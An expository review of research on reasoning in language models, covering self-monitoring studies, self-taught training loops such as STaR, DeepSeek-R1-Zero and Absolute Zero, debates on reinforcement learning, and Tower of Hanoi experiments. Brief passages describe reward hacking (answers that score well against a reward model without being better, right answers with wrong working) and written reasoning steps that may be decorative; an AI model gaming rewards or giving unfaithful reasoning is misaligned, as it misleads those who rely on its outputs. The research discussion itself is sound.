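Like McClelland, Li and colleagues illustrate goal-directed thought with children and Lego. A child building a spaceship divides the job into body, wings and cockpit, then notices a clear brick that would make a good windshield and stops working on the wings to use it. Li and colleagues call this setting, ordering and changing of goals *goal management*. Within self-monitoring, they distinguish verification, which checks a particular step, from evaluation, which judges whether the whole approach is working.

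The main collection contains 192,212 *traces*, or written records of reasoning. Sixteen text models produced most of them by working on 10,597 problems, and an audio model produced a few thousand. Another 18,000 came from a curated set of image problems, so not all the traces show how a model reasons unprompted. To compare models with people, Li and colleagues recorded participants thinking aloud about 30 other problems, which gave 1,346 human traces. They also collected 450 traces from 15 of the text models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 marked each element as absent, partly present or present.

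Every element that appeared in the human traces also appeared in the models' traces, but people and models differed in when they used them. The 30 problems ranged from story problems with a definite solution to open-ended cases. On a length-adjusted version of the scale from 0 to 2, people's goal management was 0.09 higher on the open-ended problems than on the story problems, while models' was 0.39 lower. Self-awareness was 0.11 higher in people and 0.16 lower in models. Models also verified and evaluated their work much less on the open-ended problems, while people monitored themselves about equally on both kinds.

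Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to monitor themselves through training on problems with checkable answers, and so do it less on other problems. Gandhi and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because rewards for correct answers strengthened checking in Countdown. But the comparison of people and models used 30 problems and open models from 2025 or earlier. It also compared transcribed speech with text shaped by training, and a person speaking aloud may leave out steps that a model would write.

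When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning tended to be less coherent, and they said things like "I am not good at this type of problems." Models' traces were nearly as coherent when the answer was wrong as when it was right. A clearer sign of failure in models was less monitoring. The share of reasoning spent on verification was 71 percent lower in wrong traces than in right ones, and the share spent on evaluation was 44 percent lower.

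Backtracking helped Llama learn Countdown, but it was associated with failure on problems that called for a step-by-step procedure. A solver mostly backtracks after something has gone wrong, so backtracking can be useful and still be more common in failed attempts.

Li and colleagues then used the successful traces to find the sequence of elements most closely associated with success on each type of problem, and instructed models to follow it. On a dilemma, for example, a model had to identify the conflicting values, list ways to resolve the conflict and work out the consequences of each. The instructions raised the accuracy of the strongest models by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems overall and by 18.8 points on dilemmas. The weakest group lost 3.6 points on average across all types of problem, perhaps because following a plan was too demanding. Results also varied widely between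 models. On dilemmas, Olmo-3-32B-Think gained 32 points and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 26.

Dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 judged the responses against a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the gain may therefore come from the responses becoming more like Claude's. If the gain is real, the stronger models could carry out a suitable plan but often failed to choose it. Choosing a plan is part of cognitive control, and in this experiment the researchers did it for the models.

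### Does the written subgoal guide the work?

Both studies count what models write, which may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A transformer performs many calculations before it produces each word. It could find 30 − 25 + 3 during those calculations and write "I need 8" only because similar remarks appear in its training text.

An experimenter could test this by changing a subgoal after the model writes it. Suppose a model has just written that it will make 8 from 25, 30 and 3, and the experimenter changes the 8 to 15 before letting it continue. If the written subgoal guides the work, the model should now try to make 15, which it can do with (30 − 25) × 3. If it writes 30 − 25 + 3 anyway, the altered line did not control the search. The final answer alone would not show whether the model followed the false subgoal, because a model that did might multiply 15 by 4, get 60 instead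 of 32, then start again and reach 32.

Several studies have intervened in this way. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly changes the numbers in a written step and then makes the model answer immediately. If the model's prediction barely changes, the paper calls the step "decorative". *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step with one that contradicts it and reruns the system from that point. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has a different model write the next step in one of its interventions.

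*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered single steps by deleting them, rewording them or replacing them with filler. In the vast majority of cases, this had no meaningful effect on whether the model reached the right answer. The study attributes this to repetition within the chain, though it could also mean that most written steps do nothing. The Countdown example is repetitive too. If someone deletes the line that sets 8 as the subgoal, the line above it still shows that the other numbers must give 8. To find out whether a model uses the subgoal, an experimenter would have to change every line that reveals it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* partly does this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too.

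*Reasoning Models Know What's Important* also measured how each alteration changed the network's later internal activity. Deletions and filler generally disturbed it more than rewording did, but the disturbances did not sort the steps into types with different functions. Studies that count habits such as setting subgoals and checking classify steps by their wording, so they may group together steps that do different things inside the model. Li and colleagues raise a related concern about their own categories, and propose changing the outcome of a verification step to see whether the answer changes with it.

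Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder experiment shows that the content of the examples affected what Llama learned, but not that any particular subgoal affected an answer. In the letter-rewriting task, where Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, some solutions reached the right letter through invalid steps. Such solutions were especially common when the network learned by imitating its own successful attempts, because it copied the invalid steps along with the useful ones. Reinforcement learning also compared successes with failures on the same problem, which discouraged steps that were common in the failures.

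Models can also use a habit without writing it down. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trained small Llama models to write a special marker when they should return to an earlier point in a Countdown solution. They did considerably better than models given ordinary fine-tuning, even when the test procedure allowed no backtracking. The study suggests that learning when to use the marker taught them to judge whether a partial solution was promising. Its larger model calculated more accurately than the smaller one but solved fewer puzzles, because its calculations missed the target.

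## Language models that teach themselves from their own attempts

A program can generate any number of Countdown puzzles and check every answer, so a model can practice on them indefinitely. Researchers have extended this kind of practice to mathematics and programming. At first the models wrote only the solutions, but over several years researchers had them write the problems too. These systems are among the closest to the self-teaching that McClelland thought a goal-directed learner would need.

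### Keeping the solutions that work

In 2022, researchers who wanted a language model to reason in writing had two options. They could train it on worked solutions, which somebody had to write, or they could put a few solutions in its context, which usually worked less well than training it to give bare answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write its own training material. (STaR is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner".) They started with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, a handful of worked examples, and thousands of questions that came with answers but no solutions. Their method is a loop:

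1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a solution and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the answer key and keeps the solution if they match.
3. If they don't match, the model gets the right answer as a hint and writes a solution that leads to it. The program stores this solution without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the stored solutions, and the new version goes back to the first step.

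Without the third step, the model learns nothing from its failures and stops improving once it can solve no new problems. On addition problems, a model without hints had to master two-digit numbers before it made progress with three digits, whereas a model with hints improved at several lengths together. After one round with hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent. After 16 rounds, it solved 89.5 percent of sums with up to five digits, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained on answers alone. When the researchers later added longer numbers to the training, the model also solved many sums with nine and ten digits, lengths it had never practiced.

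CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with questions such as "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" GPT-J scored 36.6 percent on it with worked examples in its prompt, and 60.0 percent after training on answers alone. The loop raised the score to 68.8 percent without hints and 72.5 percent with them, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. On grade-school math word problems, the score rose only from 3.1 to 10.7 percent.

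The loop's weak point is its filter, which checks the answer but not the reasoning. A model that guesses on a question with five options has a one in five chance of being right, and some of the stored solutions merely repeated the question as if it were an argument. When Zelikman and colleagues generated more varied attempts at each problem, they got more right answers with wrong working, and in the addition task the written steps gradually became meaningless. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, solved too few problems to start the loop. Researchers still use the method for comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that training of this kind often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

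### Learning from marks alone

STaR throws away wrong solutions that it can't repair, although they contain information about what to avoid. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that also learns from wrong attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with its base model, which has 671 billion weights and had learned only to continue text, and trained it by reinforcement learning without worked solutions.

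The model writes 16 attempts at each question. A program awards points for a correct final answer and for following the required layout, which separates the reasoning from the answer. The training method, GRPO, then subtracts the average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

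Suppose two of the eight attempts in a group are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 for each right attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875 across the group, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.433. Each right attempt gets a value of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. A right attempt gets a higher value when success is rarer, so if only one of the eight is right, it gets +2.65.

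If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method also applies one number to an entire attempt, so a false start in a successful solution becomes more likely along with the steps that worked.

DeepSeek ran this training for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's solutions also became much longer. It began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one stage it suddenly started to write "wait" much more often. DeepSeek rewarded these changes only insofar as they led to right answers.

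DeepSeek deliberately left out worked solutions. It argues that people's solutions often omit reflection and checking, and that imitating them may prevent a model from finding better methods. This conflicts with McClelland's emphasis on teaching, but DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had already seen a lot of written reasoning, because its training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code and many answers written by OpenAI's models. As with Qwen in Countdown, the model probably already had some of the habits that helped it during practice.

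R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The company began building the public version, DeepSeek-R1, by fine-tuning the base model on several thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, which human annotators had helped rewrite in a more conversational style. The resulting intermediate version scored 59.0 percent on the AIME, and later training raised the score to 79.8 percent.

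### A model that writes its own problems

DeepSeek's model still depended on large collections of questions with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write the questions too. The same model sets the problems and solves them. All the problems concern short Python programs, and the Python interpreter supplies the answers by running them.

Take a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item. Given [1, 2, 3], it returns [2, 1]. The system can turn this into three kinds of problem:

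- **Deduction.** Given the program and [1, 2, 3], predict the result.
- **Abduction.** Given the program and the result [2, 1], find an input that produces it. Both [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 9] are correct, so the checker runs the program on the solver's input and compares the results.
- **Induction.** Given several inputs with their results and a short description, write the program. The checker tests it on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

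In each round, the problem-setter reads a few earlier problems and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description. The system runs each program in Python and rejects any that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. The solver makes several attempts at each problem, Python checks them, and training updates the model in both roles. The researchers started the loop with a single program that returns its input.

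The problem-setter also needs a reward. It earns zero for problems that the solver always fails or always solves, because the solver then has no better and worse attempts to compare. For any other problem, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns it 0.75.

Under this formula, a problem solved once in eight attempts earns the most, 0.875. A very hard problem usually earns nothing, because the solver fails all eight attempts. If the solver has a chance p of succeeding at each attempt, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8.

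| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Problem-setter's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.29 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 90% | almost 0% | 0.10 |

The average reward peaks at a success rate of about 26 percent, so the problem-setter does best with problems that the solver usually fails but sometimes solves. As the solver improves, old problems bring less reward, and the problem-setter has to write harder ones. The problem-setter is rewarded for the solver's failures, with no reward for what the solver learns.

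Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 already specialized for programming. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on three programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on six mathematics tests, although it had practiced only on programs. Averaged over both subjects, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected.

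The results behind that average differ by subject. PRIME-Zero, which started from the same Qwen model and trained on 484,000 human-selected items from both subjects, did better in mathematics, at 45.8 percent, but much worse in programming. The transfer from programs to mathematics is also less extreme than it looks in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. They report that models trained on human programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average, but most of those models started from a version of Qwen that was already much better at mathematics, which left them less to gain. Two that started from the same programming model as theirs gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than the 15.2 points theirs gained.

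Larger models gained more. In the specialized Qwen family, overall scores rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion weights and by over 13 points for one with 14 billion. When writing programs from examples, the trained models often put a step-by-step plan in the comments, which are notes that Python ignores, although nobody had asked them to. The programs in Qwen's original training text presumably contained many such comments.

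The "zero" in the method's name refers only to the practice material. Qwen had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and without that training it could not have written a valid program.

### The successors

Many later systems use the same division into problem-setter and solver. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes R-Zero, which trains the two roles as separate copies of one model, and Agent0, which extends the method to tasks that require tools. *LongZero* (2026) applies the method to long documents, where the problem-setter must also write the document and keep it consistent with the question and the answer.

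These systems tend to stop improving, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) gives a plausible reason. Most of them judge a problem only by how often the solver succeeds. A problem can be hard because it requires a new idea, or because it strings together so many trivial operations that the solver is bound to make a mistake. The problem-setter earns the same reward for either kind, and the second is easier to write, so over time it produces artificially complicated problems that teach the solver little. According to *SPADE* (2026), PasoDoble, whose problem-setter draws on a store of knowledge from pretraining data, kept improving beyond the point where R-Zero stopped.

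A different solution is to reward the problem-setter for what the learner learns. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes programs, and a learner trains on their output by predicting each next piece of data. The generator's reward depends on whether this output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Random or already familiar output should therefore earn little reward. Both networks start with random weights, so neither has read any human text. The learner still became steadily better at predicting natural data, and it could learn new tasks from examples in its context. This is much closer to learning from nothing than Absolute Zero was, but predicting data is far short of solving competition problems.

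### Does practice create new ability?

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose fivefold. Shortly after R1-Zero appeared, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this kind of practice mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, rather than giving it new abilities. Their evidence comes from giving the base model, which has not had this practice, more attempts.

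If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 percent, the model nearly always fails on a single attempt, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 percent. A model that scores low on single attempts can therefore still be able to solve many of the problems if given more attempts.

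Practice can raise the single-attempt score while reducing the number of such problems. In the following invented example, training greatly improves a model's chance of solving one problem and reduces its already small chance of solving another.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Trained model, one attempt | 60% | 0.05% | 30% |
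| Base model, 256 attempts | almost 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Trained model, 256 attempts | almost 100% | 12% | 56% |

The way attempts are marked helps explain this outcome. If the model solves problem B in 1 percent of attempts, about 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the model rarely learns anything from that problem. Meanwhile, training on problem A keeps changing the weights, and nothing in those changes preserves the rare approach that solves problem B.

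Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

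With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5 percent of the time. Leaving aside one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems. Luck is an even less likely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

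Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that it already tended to write solutions of that kind. This check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. In this comparison, imitating a stronger model extended what a model could solve, but practice alone did not. The study was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

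The finding is well supported for the models tested, but it uses "ability" in an unusual sense. A student who goes from solving one problem in a hundred to solving most of them has learned something by any ordinary standard. Someone using the base model would also need to recognize the one good solution among 256, which these tests did with an answer key. Practice builds part of that selection into the weights, so the model produces the good solution without anyone having to pick it out.

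Greater reliability can also let a model solve problems it almost never solved before, even if it learns no new steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 60 percent of the time. It will get all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would usually all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 95 percent, about 36 percent of its attempts will succeed.

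This gives a reason to expect more from longer training. As steps become reliable, the model occasionally solves problems it used to always fail, and it can then learn from those successes. The runs that Yue and colleagues studied may have been too short for this, and it remains open whether much larger runs would produce a model that beats the base model. But in their runs, the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts shrank as training went on, and raising the attempts per question during training from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. DeepSeek's run was far larger, but its report doesn't give the base model's results with hundreds of attempts.

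A more direct test uses problems that the base model never solves. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter-rewriting task, reinforcement learning enabled a network to solve problems of a kind that it had previously failed to solve in over a thousand attempts each. That network had practiced only single steps beforehand, whereas a large language model has probably seen something like most competition problems in its training text, so practice has less to add. The two results are therefore compatible. Practice can combine steps that a model already knows into new procedures, but on familiar kinds of problem it may mainly select from procedures the model already has.

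### Why easy problems matter

Whether practice teaches a model to reason step by step depends on the mix of problems. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved a theorem about this for a very simple transformer and a very simple task. The input lists the links of two chains in scrambled order, followed by a starting point. For example, the links might be F→C, A→D, C→B and D→E, with A as the start. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains the start, in this case E. It may write intermediate points, but only the final answer earns a reward.

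If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve such problems at every length in a single step. A model that writes out its steps can solve them in many ways, from following the chain directly to going back and forth along the right chain for a long time before reaching the end. Both earn the same reward.

According to the theorem, the model will still learn the direct route if enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. Training time then grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. Once the model has learned to step forward, it can do so from any starting point, including those it never practiced. But if every problem starts far from the end, training time grows exponentially with the chain's length, and in practice the model learns nothing.

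A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that at each step the model follows the chain correctly 90 percent of the time, and otherwise jumps to a random place on either chain. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. On a problem with two steps, it avoids jumping 81 percent of the time and finishes at the right end 90.5 percent of the time. If its accuracy per step improves from 90 to 91 percent, its success rate rises by about 0.9 percentage points, which is large enough to detect during training. On a problem with 100 steps, it almost always jumps at some point, so it is right about half the time. The same improvement raises its success rate by less than 0.003 percentage points, so the reward barely depends on whether the model took a better step.

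Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They rated each problem's difficulty by how much reasoning it needed. After practicing only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9 percent of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2 percent after practicing on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15. When the mix stopped at 10, it still solved 91.6 percent of problems at difficulty 15, so it could solve problems much harder than those it had practiced. Practice on very easy problems alone did not work either.

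In another experiment, the base model was trained only on solutions to easier problems than those used in reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on problems of difficulty 1 to 17, it solved 78.7 percent of problems of difficulty 20, compared with 43.2 percent after reinforcement learning on difficulty 20 alone. This supports the view that reinforcement learning can extend a method beyond the problems a model has seen, although the researchers don't say how often the base model would have solved the hard problems given hundreds of attempts.

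The proof applies to a transformer with one layer and no softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into proportions. It also assumes that the model is slightly more likely to step forward than backward before practice begins. The theorem is compatible with Yue and colleagues' position because it starts from a weak tendency that the model already has. But it also shows how practice can turn such a tendency into a dependable procedure for problems of any length.

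The choice of problems may matter more to McClelland's claim than this dispute does. Easy problems enabled these models to learn a method for hard ones, just as partly solved grids made the Sudoku network HRM more accurate on its hardest puzzles. McClelland's proposal includes teaching as well as practice, and combining the two also seems to help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first finds problems that a base model can barely solve, or can't solve, in many attempts. It then trains the model on those problems with guidance from a teacher, before ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, this raised both the single-attempt score and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. The teacher introduced the new ways of reasoning, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation can add what practice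 alone does not.

### What people still supply

McClelland's learner carries out its own practice and partly chooses it. STaR and R1-Zero carry out their own practice, but people choose the questions. Absolute Zero also chooses its problems, but within a format that Zhao and colleagues designed. An instruction tells the model which of the three kinds of problem to write and asks for one unlike the examples. The researchers decide that the model should practice and on what kind of task, so it can't decide that it would learn more from geometry or that it has practiced enough. A person preparing for an examination might make all these decisions because of a goal that matters to them, whereas the model has only its reward to guide its choice of problems.

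People also supply the verifier, and the method works best where one is reliable and easy to run. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from its reinforcement learning because it is hard to tell whether they are correct, and instead used questions whose answer is a number or a formula. A proof checker can, however, mark proofs written in a formal language. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, self-play also works remarkably well in other fields where a program can check the results.

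Nothing comparable exists for essays, advice or most scientific judgments. The usual substitute is a *reward model*, a network that learns from ranked pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. DeepSeek trained one for general helpfulness on 66,000 pairs that its earlier model had ranked. A language model trained too long against a reward model finds answers that score well without being better. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

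Another substitute is to ask a language model to judge each answer, but the judge can't reliably reward work that is better than it can recognize. Some researchers train models to evaluate other evaluations, or have groups of models judge one another. Zelikman and colleagues suggested a simpler method for questions without an answer key: treating the most common answer among many attempts as the right one. This can work when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, but it rewards a mistake that most attempts share.

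## The Tower of Hanoi and the control of long plans

Practice against a verifier can make each step of a solution more reliable, but a long solution fails if even one step is wrong. The Tower of Hanoi tests reliability over many steps with few other complications. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and several disks of different sizes, which start on A with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to C, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

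The largest disk can't go to C until all the others are on B, so moving the others to B is a natural subgoal. The largest disk then moves to C, and the others move from B onto it. Moving the others is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the solver can use the same method again, with a new subgoal for the second-largest disk, and so on down to a single disk. A method that uses itself on smaller cases is *recursive*.

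If moving the smaller disks takes M moves each time, the whole puzzle takes 2M + 1. One disk takes 1 move, so two disks take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, because doubling 2^(n−1) − 1 and adding 1 gives 2^n − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk must move at least once, and the whole stack of smaller disks must move to another peg before its first move and again after its last.

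The same moves follow from a rule without subgoals. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With three disks, the smallest goes from A to C, then to B, to A and back to C, which completes the puzzle. With an even number of disks, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. A correct list of moves is therefore no evidence that the solver planned in subgoals.

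### A thousand moves without a mistake

If a solver gets each move right with the same probability p, and a single mistake ruins the run, the chance of a perfect run with n disks is p^(2^n − 1).

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |
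| 20 | 1,048,575 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

A solver that gets each move right 99 percent of the time usually solves the puzzle with five disks but almost never with ten. So a sudden drop in success as the puzzle grows doesn't by itself show that the solver lacks the method. This calculation assumes that the solver never corrects its mistakes, whereas a careful person would notice an illegal move and take it back.

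### The collapse in Apple's experiments

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported such a drop in some of the best models then available (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). They tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such training, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal, even if it was longer than necessary.

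The researchers used three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

On the easiest puzzles, the models without extended thinking did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds failed completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

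The accumulation of errors over many moves explains much of this. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its attempts with eight disks, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3 percent per move. At that accuracy, it would solve nine disks about 3 percent of the time, so 25 attempts could easily all fail. Shojaee and colleagues describe the model as collapsing at nine disks, but a small, constant error rate per move would produce much the same result.

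Two other results are harder to explain this way. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, but got past move 100 with ten. It also solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the models' skill depended more on familiarity with the puzzle than a general ability to plan would.

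Shojaee and colleagues also put the recursive method in the prompt, written as a short program in plain language. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This matters for teaching networks explicit rules, because the models were given a correct rule and could not carry it through.

Supplying this famous method may not have helped because the models had already learned it. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no real improvement. But the method they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search that tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a solver still has to do most of the work of finding the answer. The Hanoi result is better evidence because the recursive method determines every move.

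### What the critics got right

Some critics argued that the models had run out of tokens, which is a fair objection for very large puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens would have fewer than two tokens per move, too few to write a move down. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than twelve disks.

A lack of space doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves and the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models for complete Hanoi solutions, and none of the answers was cut off. A constant error rate would produce such early mistakes. A solver that goes wrong once in 50 moves makes its first mistake around move 50 on average, however long the puzzle is.

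A second objection concerned River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Models shouldn't be marked as failing those versions. The revised paper includes only versions with fewer than six pairs, on the grounds that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. The models' failures with three pairs still count, because that version has a solution.

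*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that would print the moves for fifteen disks. They were very often right, and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, but its result is easy to believe, since programming textbooks have used this example for decades. The models could therefore state the rule generally and exactly, but left the computer to carry out the moves. They may also have recalled the rule rather than worked it out.

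The *Comment* concludes that the models' reasoning was intact and that the original test measured the work of listing moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that teachers still ask students to do integrals by hand, even though software can do them, to find out what the students understand. Each side is right about a different ability. Writing the program requires knowing the rule, while listing the moves requires applying it hundreds of times without losing track of the disks. The models failed at the second task, and Shojaee and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

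All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Language models have since become much better at long logic puzzles, so the strongest models of 2026 can probably manage more disks. However, researchers seem to have published few Hanoi scores for them. *LEAD* (2026) still uses the Tower of Hanoi and a version of Checker Jumping to study long tasks. It has models write down each move and the resulting position, which separates mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in tracking the pieces.

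### Effort in people and models

Apple's oddest finding was that the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but shorter ones again as the puzzles neared the size at which the models began to fail. Most of the chains were still far below the length limit. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes this as a sign that the models implicitly recognized they could not finish and reduced their effort. Their training suggests a simpler explanation, since methods such as GRPO never reward long attempts at problems a model always fails. Nobody has tested this explanation on these puzzles, and the shorter chains could have both causes.

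On problems that models can handle, their effort looks more like people's. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study led by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, in which people and reasoning models worked on the same seven types of problem. The researchers timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' tokens. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same pattern held across types of problem, with arithmetic taking the least time and the fewest tokens, and the ARC challenge, a set of puzzles about transforming colored grids, taking the most of both.

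The agreement is interesting because nobody designed the models to match people in this respect. But it is weak evidence that models and people solve problems in the same way, because almost any solver that works in steps will take longer on a problem with more steps. Andrea Gregor de Varda, who ran the comparison, points out that the models' chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and he thinks the real computation probably happens elsewhere in the network. The number of tokens may therefore measure how much work a model does without showing what that work is.

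### A million moves, one at a time

If the difficulty lies in keeping a long run free of errors, breaking it up should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They made a new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended thinking, for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and a program passed these to the next call.

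The program also made the model vote. It called the model repeatedly for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

where k is the lead required. With p at 99.9 percent and no voting, a million-move run would contain about a thousand mistakes. A required lead of two reduces the error rate to one in a million moves, which still gives only a 35 percent chance of a perfect run. With a lead of three, the error rate is about one in a billion, and the chance of a perfect run is 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer runs need only slightly more votes.

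Voting works here because each call makes a single move. If each call had to make 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would return a correct sequence, so the program would almost never find two correct answers that agreed.

The formula also assumes that different calls make different mistakes. This was true for most moves, but a few were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that the model was more often wrong when its answer was long or badly formatted. The program therefore discarded such answers instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The system completed all the moves without an error.

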